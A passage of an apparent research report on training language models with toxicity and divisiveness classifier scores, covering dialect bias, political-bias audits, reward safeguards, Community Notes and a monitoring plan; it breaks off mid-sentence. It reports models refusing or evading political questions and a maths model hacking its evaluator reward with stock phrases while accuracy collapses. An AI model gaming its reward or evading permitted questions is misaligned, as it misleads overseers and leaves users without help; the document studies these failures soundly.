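
### Human ratings after heavy filtering

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind found similar drawbacks in a larger model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), they used Perspective to remove web documents that scored above a threshold, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22 per cent of the documents. The team also tried PPLM and a filter on the finished model's output.

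These methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured automatically. The ordinary model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44 per cent of harmless prompts. Strict filtering of the training text reduced this to 17 per cent, and filtering the output as well reduced it to 1 per cent.

People also rated the filtered models' output as less toxic, so the improvement was real. But the automatic scores became a poor measure of the toxicity that remained. People found far fewer toxic continuations among those Perspective scored above 0.75 than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives.

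When a model writes less toxic text, false positives make up a larger share of the remaining flags, so a rise in that share doesn't by itself prove that filtering has damaged the model.

The kind of false positive is more worrying, because 30.2 per cent of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score down further would mostly have removed such texts, with little benefit to anyone. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further optimisation would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

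The automatic scores also differed by dialect. When prompted with tweets in African American English, the strictly filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation 22 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for white-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each. A developer who relied on the automatic scores might have tried to remove a difference that human raters didn't find.

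The strictly filtered model was about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering hurt prediction more on text about women than about men, on text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and on African American English than on white-aligned English. The model's writing remained almost as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so a developer who read only a few samples could easily have missed the problem.

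Even a small change in perplexity doesn't show that a filter is fair. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering the output can't raise the loss per word, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by more than

−(log ε)/n

where ε is the smallest share of outputs that the filter accepts and n is the length of the text. If a filter accepts a quarter of all outputs and each is 100 words long, the loss rises by at most 0.014. That limit would hold even if the filter rejected every text about women. Perplexity can therefore reveal damage, but a good result can't rule it out.

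### Reward models and African American English

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for the same kind of bias. These models score general qualities such as helpfulness and safety, so the test shows whether the bias extends beyond toxicity classifiers.

Software translated 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. A reward model was right if it gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 reward models were right less often on the translated texts than on the originals, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

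The four-point loss is modest, but some individual errors were serious. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but in the translated version it favoured an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English than to replies in African American English when the prompt itself was in African American English. The differences ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

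These results depend on the translation software. Speakers of the dialect said it preserved meaning well but rated the naturalness of its translations only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect.

On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six reward models gave mainstream English higher scores, nine gave African American English higher scores, and two showed no significant difference. The texts came mostly from Twitter and had no prompts, so they weren't a very natural test of a reward model. There is fairly good evidence that reward models are less accurate on African American English, but only weak evidence that they generally score it lower.

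It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English trusted a chatbot less when it used that dialect than when it used standard English. A preference for replies in standard English may therefore suit many users, but no one benefits from errors about which answer is better.

### One classifier for labelling, filtering and grading

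The DeepMind study used Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the resulting models. Both uses were common. In a 2026 review of 241 papers on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found that 29 used it to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. Of the rest, 50 used it to study online discussion, 83 used it as a baseline for testing other classifiers, and 18 were critiques.

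Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers and steering methods, then used Perspective again to judge the results. A consistent error can persist through every step of this process. If Perspective scores harmless sentences about gay people as too toxic, a filter based on those scores removes them, and a model trained on the remaining text writes fewer of them. Perspective then rates that model better than one that could still write such sentences.

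Hartmann and colleagues argue from the literature that this circular use amplified Perspective's errors instead of exposing them. They did not measure the amplification, but the mechanism is clear. The DeepMind team avoided this circularity by asking people to judge the text, and so discovered that most of the remaining high scores were wrong.

The scores also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions, and it didn't announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of about 100,000 prompts. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 when researchers scored them in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023.

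HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford, had used Perspective to grade the output of 37 language models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the stored output again, the toxicity results of 13 models changed, which moved 24 models up or down the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th place to 23rd although its output was the same.

Newer versions of Perspective usually rated old output as less toxic, so a method tested in 2023 could seem better than one from 2020 merely because the scoring had changed. For one method of reducing toxicity, the average worst-case score fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication.

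Once Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to check old results in this way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these as a fixed record for comparison, but not to score new texts.

### How developers score political even-handedness

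AI companies have recently paid more attention to political bias than to divisiveness, partly because of political pressure and complaints from users. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions an American executive order of July 2025 that aims to keep "woke" AI systems out of government. In a study described by Harrison (2025) in an article for Stanford's business school, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

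The usual aim is even-handedness, meaning equal treatment of opposing political views. An even-handed chatbot can still produce divisive content, for example by writing equally vicious attacks on both parties.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit based on 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for help with the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. The company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers for even-handedness, mention of opposing views and refusal. These are the results for four of the six models tested:

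| Model | Even-handed | Mentions opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 per cent. All of these models now have successors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers, which is a reason for caution, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92 per cent of the time.

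Anthropic has rewarded models for political traits during training since early 2024. In what it calls character training, a model gets a higher reward for answers that are closer to a written list of traits. One trait is a commitment not to produce rhetoric that could "sow division" or serve as propaganda. Another is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and a third is a willingness to discuss political issues in a balanced way.

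So at least one major developer, Anthropic, has rewarded a model for avoiding divisive rhetoric. But this was one trait among many, and Anthropic gives no separate results for it. Claude's low refusal rates suggest that training on all the traits together didn't make it avoid politics, perhaps because the training also explicitly rewarded discussing it. The rates can't show what would happen if a model were rewarded only for avoiding divisive rhetoric.

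OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar audit with about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political positions. GPT-5 graded answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

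Of these kinds of bias, amplifying the user's stance is the closest to divisiveness, since it includes repeating an angry user's charged language. It was among the three most common kinds, while unjustified refusals were rare. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. However, GPT-5 judged its own family of models, and the older models' scores were already low, at 0.138 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

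OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because it counts all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. The company wanted an evaluation that would help it "test and train" its models, but it doesn't say that it used the grader's scores as a reward, so the published results are an audit of the models and don't show what training on those scores would do.

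Other researchers have trained models with scores for political slant or balance, rather than hostility between groups. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward for politically balanced answers that gives no reward to unhelpful answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports training models on answers picked by a reward that favoured either conservative or liberal arguments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labelled training examples by editorial perspective to make a model more even-handed when it later received the label "UNBIASED".

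### Refusals and evasive answers

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) grades a pair of answers as even-handed if the model helps both sides equally or declines both equally. A chatbot can therefore be graded even-handed for refusing to help either side, so an even-handedness score needs a refusal rate beside it.

Across 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, the researchers in that audit confirmed 790 refusals among almost 74,000 passages, or about 1 per cent. They judged 14.5 per cent of the pairs they graded to be uneven, with the worst results on gender, immigration and climate change. Refusals don't explain this pattern, since it also appeared in four models that almost never refused.

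The measured size of the problem depends on the grader. Three language models graded the same pairs and rated between 85.9 and 97.2 per cent of them even-handed, though the same topics scored worst with all three.

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where passages a model wrote to be neutral fell between its own arguments for and against a position. The wording of the request accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. Of the rest, the language of the prompt explained about five times as much as the choice of model, although the effect of the language is hard to separate from the effect of the particular translation. An auditor can average over many wordings, as these researchers did, but a training reward that scores one answer at a time is also affected by accidents of phrasing.

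Refusals can themselves be uneven. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8 per cent. Analysing one border dispute but objecting to the premise of a similar one is a form of bias.

Political subject matter alone can cause refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused a set of politically sensitive requests, then removed the concept "political" from the model's internal representation of them. The refusal rate fell by nearly 50 percentage points. This is similar to topic confounding in a classifier, except that the topic leads to a refusal instead of a higher score. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, fairly old model, and the experiment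 doesn't show which part of its training made it so sensitive to political topics.

Polite evasion is harder to count than refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that refusals range from brief denials to long answers that explain the refusal or send the user elsewhere, and that open-source tools are much worse at detecting them than proprietary models. A detector may not count an answer such as "There are many views on this" as a refusal.

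Graders can also miss evasive answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In an audit, this error makes a model look better than it is, and if the ratings were used in training, they would reward evasion.

Hedging is also difficult to judge. Anthropic's measure of opposing views depends partly on qualifications such as "however" and "although". These are useful in an answer to an open question but may be unwelcome when a student asks for the best case for one side of a debate. A model that learned to add them everywhere would score better without becoming fairer.

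Not every political difference comes from a reward. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, found that ten models had higher perplexity on texts by far-right and nationalist parties than on texts by social-democratic ones, in data covering 37 languages. The pattern was much the same before and after the models learned to follow instructions, so it probably comes from the original training text. Researchers can attribute a gap to a reward only by comparing the same model before and after training with it. The toxicity experiments did this, but the political audits didn't.

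### Training on scores for divisiveness

At least one experiment has trained a model on scores for political divisiveness. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) wanted to help publishers make news articles more engaging without making them more polarising. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 13,508 *New York Times* articles from 1 to 10 for engagement and political divisiveness. On about 1,000 articles, its divisiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings.

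GPT-4o-mini then rewrote every article twice, once to make it more engaging and once to make it less so, and rated the new versions. Llama-3-8B was trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair. The divisiveness score determined which version was preferred, so it served as a training signal even without the usual separate reward model.

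The researchers trained several versions of the model for different goals and had each rewrite articles that it hadn't learned from. A different model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared the results with the originals:

| Goal of the training | Change in engagement | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low polarisation only | −3.24 | −3.29 |
| Both, starting from a less polarising model | −0.05 | −0.78 |
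| Both, starting from an engaging model | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |

Training on the divisiveness score alone lowered it by about a third of the scale, but made the articles less engaging by almost the same amount. Adding engagement as a goal kept the articles engaging but left most of the polarisation in place. In another test, the team raised the weight on low polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 in the model that started out engaging. Their estimates imply that this lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1.

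The experiment may exaggerate how boring text has to be to be less divisive. The versions with low polarisation scores were usually those that GPT-4o-mini had written to be less engaging. These averaged 3.1 for polarisation, against 5.9 for the more engaging versions. A model that learned to prefer the low-scoring versions would therefore learn to write dull articles as well as less divisive ones. Pairs that were equally engaging but differed in hostility would give a fairer test.

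A bigger problem is that the score's meaning is unclear. Cheng and colleagues use polarisation and political slant interchangeably. They acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini was in effect rating how far each article leaned left, because the newspaper's articles range from neutral to left-leaning. An article can lean left without setting groups against each other, so the drop of 3.29 points could reflect less hostility, less slant or less political substance.

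The training may have affected more than topic. The model trained for both goals used less provocative language and gave a more balanced view of the issue than the model trained only for engagement. Both changes could plausibly make an article less divisive. But Gemini rated these features as well as the polarisation, so its ratings of them are not independent evidence.

### How far do the toxicity results carry over?

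Of these results, the harm to text that mentions minorities is the most likely to recur when models are trained on divisiveness scores. Divisive content nearly always mentions groups, so a classifier that hasn't learned to distinguish mentioning a group from being hostile to it would push a model away from both.

Harm to African American English is also likely, but its size is harder to predict. Errors over swear words should matter less, but general reward models are less accurate on the dialect, which suggests that a score can work badly on it even when it doesn't measure rudeness.

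The ratio of 400 is unlikely to recur in a modern chatbot. It came from strongly steering a small model without the quality checks that developers now normally use in training. Current models would probably still write fluently, but with vague answers, needless caveats and changes of subject. This damage would be harder to notice than GeDi's gibberish.

The toxicity experiments provide the least evidence about legitimate dissent, because they measured losses by dialect and identity, not by political content. The risk to dissent is illustrated by a 2020 article in the *New York Times* experiment, which reported that senators returning to work couldn't all get coronavirus tests, while the White House tested the president's staff frequently. Its language was fairly mild, but it scored 6 out of 10 for polarisation. The model trained for both goals kept this comparison, which was the article's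 main point, and its version also scored 6. A model under stronger pressure to lower the score might well drop the comparison.

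## Which safeguards make a classifier safer to train on?

The most promising safeguards are to reward substance together with low hostility, and to stop rewarding lower divisiveness scores once an answer is calm enough. Better data and labels reduce the classifier errors a model can exploit but are unlikely to remove them all, so a developer also needs checks that are not part of the reward. Few published experiments use divisiveness scores, and most of the evidence comes from work on toxicity, political slant, mathematics and misinformation.

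### Better examples and labels

Topic-matched pairs are the obvious remedy for topic confounding. For every hostile text about a water tax, the training data include a calm one about the same tax, so the topic no longer helps to predict the label. A classifier that supplies a reward will score several answers to the same question, so its training pairs should also be answers to the same question. Since evasive answers are rare on social media, developers would have to collect substantive, evasive and politely hostile answers to each question and have people rank them.

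Pairs can introduce shortcuts of their own. In the experiment with rewritten *New York Times* articles, the less polarising versions were also duller. If the calm texts in a dataset are usually longer, a classifier can learn to score long texts as calm, and a model trained on its scores will write long answers. Developers can check for this by training a simple classifier on length and punctuation alone. If it can tell the calm texts from the hostile ones, the real classifier can use the same shortcut.

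Pairs that differ only in dialect, or only in the group they name, deal with a different fault. A developer can use them as a test, or add a penalty to the classifier's training:

c · (s(x) − s(x′))²

Here x and x′ are the two versions, s is the score and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls the two scores together but doesn't make either of them correct, so a classifier that gave two harmless versions 0.6 each would incur no penalty. Software translations into African American English can also sound unnatural to its speakers, so a classifier might learn to treat translated text fairly but not what speakers actually write. Swapping group names doesn't always work either, because a reclaimed slur has no counterpart for the majority.

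Conversational context should help a classifier score counterspeech and testimony correctly. The classifier receives the question, any quoted text and the answer, each labelled, and scores only the answer. A model could exploit this by attributing hostile claims to somebody else, as in "Many farmers would say that city people have never done an honest day's work." The classifier's training data therefore need to include quotations that the writer endorses as well as ones the writer condemns.

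Labels can also preserve disagreement. If four labellers in ten call a text divisive, the classifier can learn to predict 0.4 instead of the majority's "no". The developer still has to decide how the reward should treat contested texts. Penalising disagreement itself rewards a model for avoiding every contested subject, but ignoring contested texts can leave coded remarks unpenalised when only some labellers recognise them.

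### A reward model that also identified groups

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to build a toxicity reward that didn't react to the mere mention of a group. They trained the reward model on six tasks at once, using Jigsaw's Civil Comments data. Two tasks were to detect toxicity and name its type, and the other four were to identify any gender, religion, race or sexual orientation that a comment mentioned. They expected that a model that had to recognise groups separately would be less likely to confuse them with toxicity.

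One team used a toxicity score, with a KL penalty, to train a small version of GPT-2. For harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 20 attempts fell from 23.4 to 0.5 per cent. For prompts about particular genders, races and religions, it fell from 37–52 per cent to 2–3 per cent. Perplexity changed by less than 10 per cent for most of these groups but rose from 71 to 95 for religion, so the model probably got worse at writing about religion. When the team removed the KL penalty, the model repeated single words over and over.

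The experiment doesn't show that the extra tasks reduced bias. Training on all six tasks raised the classifier's F1 score for toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89, but Faal and colleagues didn't train GPT-2 on a plain toxicity classifier for comparison. They also measured toxicity with Perspective, which makes its own errors on identity terms, and didn't test dialects. For the toxicity task, they kept only comments that either at least half the raters or none of them had called toxic. This excluded about 396,000 comments, or 22 per cent of the data, that a minority of raters had called toxic, and these are the most important cases for training a reward model.

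### Rewarding balance and substance together

A model can lower its divisiveness score most easily by being evasive, and rewarding substance reduces the incentive to do so. The best test of this so far is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, which concerns political slant. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts of two kinds.

Half the prompts asked the model to say how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position was, and the reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. The other half were neutral requests such as "Tell me about" a disputed topic. For each of these, the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answer with a left-slanted and a right-slanted example and placed it on a scale between them. The judge also rated the answer's substance, and the training multiplied the two results:

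| Answer to a neutral request | Balance | Substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted, substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but broken text | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the numbers matters because adding them would have given broken text a 4, as much as a substantive answer with a strong slant.

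They tested the model on 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with a different judge, GPT-5.5. Sentiment consistency, which measures whether the model uses the same tone and framing for both sides, rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent. "Helpfulness consistency" rose from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, though this is the average helpfulness of all the answers. The best of the larger commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 per cent on sentiment and 87.6 per cent on helpfulness. The trained model also scored highest with three other judges, though one of them put its sentiment consistency at only 45.2 per cent.

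Instructions alone did much less. When the researchers gave Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent. But its helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4, which a developer measuring only balance would have missed.

This is good evidence that a reward can improve balance without causing evasion, at least on American topics and in single answers. It isn't evidence about hostility, because an even-handed model can be hostile to both sides. The definition of balance also depends on Gemini's slanted examples. If the left-wing examples are milder than the right-wing ones, the midpoint between them leans right.

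A developer could apply the same method to divisiveness by multiplying (1 − s), where s is the divisiveness score, by a substance score between 0 and 1. In the water-tax case, a fully substantive answer with a divisiveness score of 0.30 would receive a reward of 0.70. An evasive answer that scored 0.05 for divisiveness and 0.2 for substance would receive 0.19. The substance score therefore discourages evasion, but it doesn't correct a classifier that misses polite hostility. A polite sneer padded with figures about reservoirs might score 0.10 for divisiveness and 0.9 for substance, and so receive 0.81, more than the fully substantive answer.

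### Stopping early

When a score is only roughly right, most of the harm comes from strong optimisation pressure, so a developer can stop training before the harm starts. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that ends a run after several declines in a row on an outside evaluation and keeps the best earlier version of the model. In a simulation, the rule ended 1.5 per cent of healthy runs slightly too soon.

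The simulation assumed that errors in successive evaluations are independent. Even then, if quality were flat, four noisy evaluations would be in descending order by chance one time in 24, so a rule that waits for only three consecutive declines will often raise false alarms in a long run. In practice, an evaluator may repeat the same mistake every time, and its scores may then not decline even when quality does.

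*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking (high scores without real quality) worked better than using an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The model was Llama 2 7B, which is now old, and GPT-4 judged the results.

Early stopping can't produce a better result than the best point in the training run. In the water-tax case, the average value of the answers rose only from 0.58 to about 0.62 before it fell, so perfect timing would have gained very little. A developer who compares hundreds of saved versions and keeps the one with the best outside score is also optimising that score, though far less strongly than training would.

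### Penalising only high scores

A gentler reward leaves low scores alone. With a threshold τ, the penalty is

max(0, s − τ)

so an answer that scores below τ gains nothing by scoring lower still. Applied to the four types of water-tax answer at λ = 0.1, the formula for the best possible result gives these shares:

| Answer | Score | Penalty on every score | Only above 0.20 | Only above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
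| Substantive | 0.30 | 23% | 56% | 78% |
| Openly hostile | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evasive | 0.05 | 72% | 39% | 20% |
| Politely hostile | 0.10 | 5% | 4% | 2% |

With the threshold at 0.30, the average value of an answer is about 0.76, which is higher than with the raw score at any level of pressure. Doubling the pressure barely changes the shares, because open hostility is already almost gone and nothing else is penalised.

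These numbers are invented, and real answers of each type would have a range of scores. The threshold also has to work across dialects. If the classifier adds 0.10 to texts in African American English, a substantive answer in that dialect scores 0.40 and is penalised at every threshold in the table. A developer could set the threshold so that, in each dialect, 95 per cent of the answers people judged calm and substantive score below it. Politely hostile answers would still avoid the penalty, and a model could learn to write hostile answers that score just under the threshold.

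*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and that reshaping the reward isn't enough if the pressure is unlimited. It therefore recommends both limiting how far the model moves and changing the reward. Here, that would mean using a KL penalty and a threshold together.

### Combining several classifiers

Averaging several classifiers reduces the errors that they don't share. If each has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical error of an average of n classifiers is

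σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four classifiers, each with an error of σ = 0.2, reduces the error to 0.10 if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reduces it only to 0.16, and adding more classifiers cannot bring it below 0.14. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for training in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Averaging reward models brings the outcome closer to what a perfect reward would achieve if the models' errors cancel out, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors. The paper also shows that the gap between a proxy and a perfect reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the optimisation pressure, so even a modest shared error can have a large effect.

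*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small model solved maths problems and earned a reward when evaluator models judged its answers correct. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. With a single evaluator, its solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

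Giving the evaluator some of the correct answers did help. With answers to 1 per cent of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly, and with 10 per cent it stayed stable. The equivalent for divisive content would be careful human ratings of a small share of the model's answers. These would probably help less, because people agree on the answers to maths problems far more than on what is divisive.

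Classifiers of divisive content are likely to share errors, particularly if they learned from the same language model's labels. A useful combination of classifiers would therefore use different labellers, definitions and sources of text. Taking the highest score instead of the average means a model has to score low on every classifier, but it also accumulates false positives. If four classifiers each wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless texts in a dialect, and do so independently, 34 per cent of those texts will be flagged by at least one classifier.

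### Asking readers

A survey can measure how text affects readers' feelings toward people on the other side, which a classifier's score only approximates. Researchers randomly give each reader one of two answers, then ask how warmly they feel toward those people. A model can't improve the survey result by finding divisive wording that a classifier misses, unless readers miss it too.

Surveys that can detect small effects are expensive because they need many readers. If two answers differ in their effect by half a degree on the feeling thermometer, and readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, detecting the difference with 80 per cent power would take about 39,000 readers for each answer. A difference of two degrees would take about 2,450. Surveys are therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot, after people have used each for several weeks, than to scoring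 single answers.

Developers can instead train a reward model to predict how readers respond. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) did this with users' "love" reactions to a chatbot's messages, and added separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received a "love" reaction. Such a predictor is still a text classifier with its own errors, and it measures pleasure, which partisans may also get from attacks on their opponents. Flattery would be less effective if the model predicted readers' answers to survey questions about the people in the text.

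A survey's result can depend on which question it asks. In *Birdwatch*, Twitter researchers Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) surveyed almost 16,000 users about misleading tweets, some of which carried a correction. People who saw a correction were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, but their ratings of its accuracy barely changed. A survey that asked only about accuracy would therefore have found no clear effect.

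### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging rewards content approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Its best-known use is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X says it shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. AI systems have written some of the notes since 2025, but people still rate them.

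"Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint. What remains is i_n, the note's appeal beyond what viewpoint explains. The algorithm doesn't know anybody's politics. It works out all these numbers from the ratings, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus

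0.15 × (sum of squared μ, i_u and i_n) + 0.03 × (sum of squared f_u and f_n)

The penalty on general appeal is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint rather than general appeal. To appear publicly, a note needs a general-appeal score (i_n) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score (f_n) between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

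Suppose that raters would give an average note 0.3 and have viewpoints of either +1 or −1. Three notes might fare as follows:

| Ratings | How the algorithm explains them | i_n |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides give 1 | general appeal | up to 0.7 |
| One side gives 1, the other 0 | mostly viewpoint (f_n = 0.5) | about 0.2 |
| One side gives 1, the other doesn't rate | five sixths viewpoint | at most about 0.12 |

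Only the first note can qualify, and only once it has enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like nine extra ratings of zero appeal, so it multiplies i_n by roughly k/(k + 9) after k ratings. The first note would therefore reach 0.40 with its twelfth rating. Waiting for enough ratings makes the system slow. X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

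There is some evidence that bridging works as intended. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, Democrats found the notes that bridging selected about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points. But the survey measured the helpfulness of corrections, not hostility between groups.

People can also game the ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated raters. A coordinated group of between 5 and 20 per cent of raters, depending on how polarised the others were, could suppress nearly all of one side's helpful notes by marking them down. Even with honest raters, more than 40 per cent of helpful notes stayed unpublished in most conditions. Real raters may behave differently, but a determined group could plausibly supply 5 per cent of the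 ratings on a subject it cares about.

A reward for raters can distort the measure too. In September 2022 the platform began to score contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's final status, and new contributors needed a good score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after this change. The share of posts whose first note ended up rated helpful rose from 6.1 to 12.6 per cent on controversial topics and from 6.2 to 19.9 per cent on other topics. Notes on controversial topics thus became less likely to succeed than other notes, though more likely to succeed than before. The platform also relaxed its definition of "helpful" around that time, which probably explains why both shares rose.

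In the first 12 weeks, the gap between the two kinds of topic widened by 8.8 percentage points (confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). Alimohammadi and colleagues suspect that raters avoided disputes or voted with the majority they expected. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They may have become less partisan, but conformity is at least as likely, because raters with minority viewpoints moved toward the majority and gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes.

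One proposed safeguard gives more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once their viewpoint is taken into account, whether or not they agree with the majority. This protects consistent dissenters, but it also gives more weight to a group that always follows the same script, because its ratings are predictable too.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using bridging as a training reward. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, the bridging algorithm would calculate i_n from those predictions, and training would make notes with a high i_n more likely. The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested. Because the ratings are predictions, a model could learn wording that simulated raters like but real raters don't.

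Bridging also has limits as a measure of divisiveness. It describes viewpoints with a single number, so if the main division among raters is between left and right, a sneer at city people could score well by winning approval from farmers in both camps. A true complaint that one side refuses to accept would get a low score, which seriously disadvantages legitimate dissent.

### A monitoring plan for a training run

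*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test a trained system against human judgements that weren't used in training, rather than rely on a high reward alone. For a reward based on divisiveness, a workable plan has five checks. The sample sizes and limits below are suggestions, and developers should set the final values before training starts.

| Check | Material | Stop and investigate if |
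|---|---|---|
| A classifier never used in training | the same answers that earn the reward | the reward improves at three checks in a row while this score doesn't |
| Blind human ratings | 300 pairs of answers, one from the starting model and one from the current model | raters find the current answers no less hostile, or less useful |
| Share of substantive answers | 1,000 fixed political questions | the share falls by 5 percentage points |
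| Left–right paired prompts | 200 pairs of matching requests | one side gets less help or a harsher tone |
| False positive rate by dialect | 430 harmless texts in each dialect | the rates differ significantly |

The separate classifier that evaluates the model should use different labels from the one that supplies the reward, and preferably a different definition of divisive content. Otherwise the two may share errors, as happened when researchers used Perspective both to steer models and to grade them. The developer also shouldn't use the separate classifier to choose between saved versions of the model.

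Human raters should see each pair in random order, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The raters should include people from the groups the answers discuss and speakers of the relevant dialects. Paying them for agreeing with each other would encourage the conformity that may have affected Community Notes. Raters can also catch polite hostility that both classifiers miss.

When counting substantive answers, the developer should record refusals, vague answers and changes of subject as separate failures. For the paired prompts, the developer should report balance and helpfulness separately and use a judge that was not used in training.

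The dialect check should cover the model's own answers as well as texts by people. A classifier's errors on a fixed set of human texts stay the same until someone retrains it, but the model's answers change throughout training. If the false positive rates in two dialects are p₁ and p₂, the number of harmless texts needed from each is approximately

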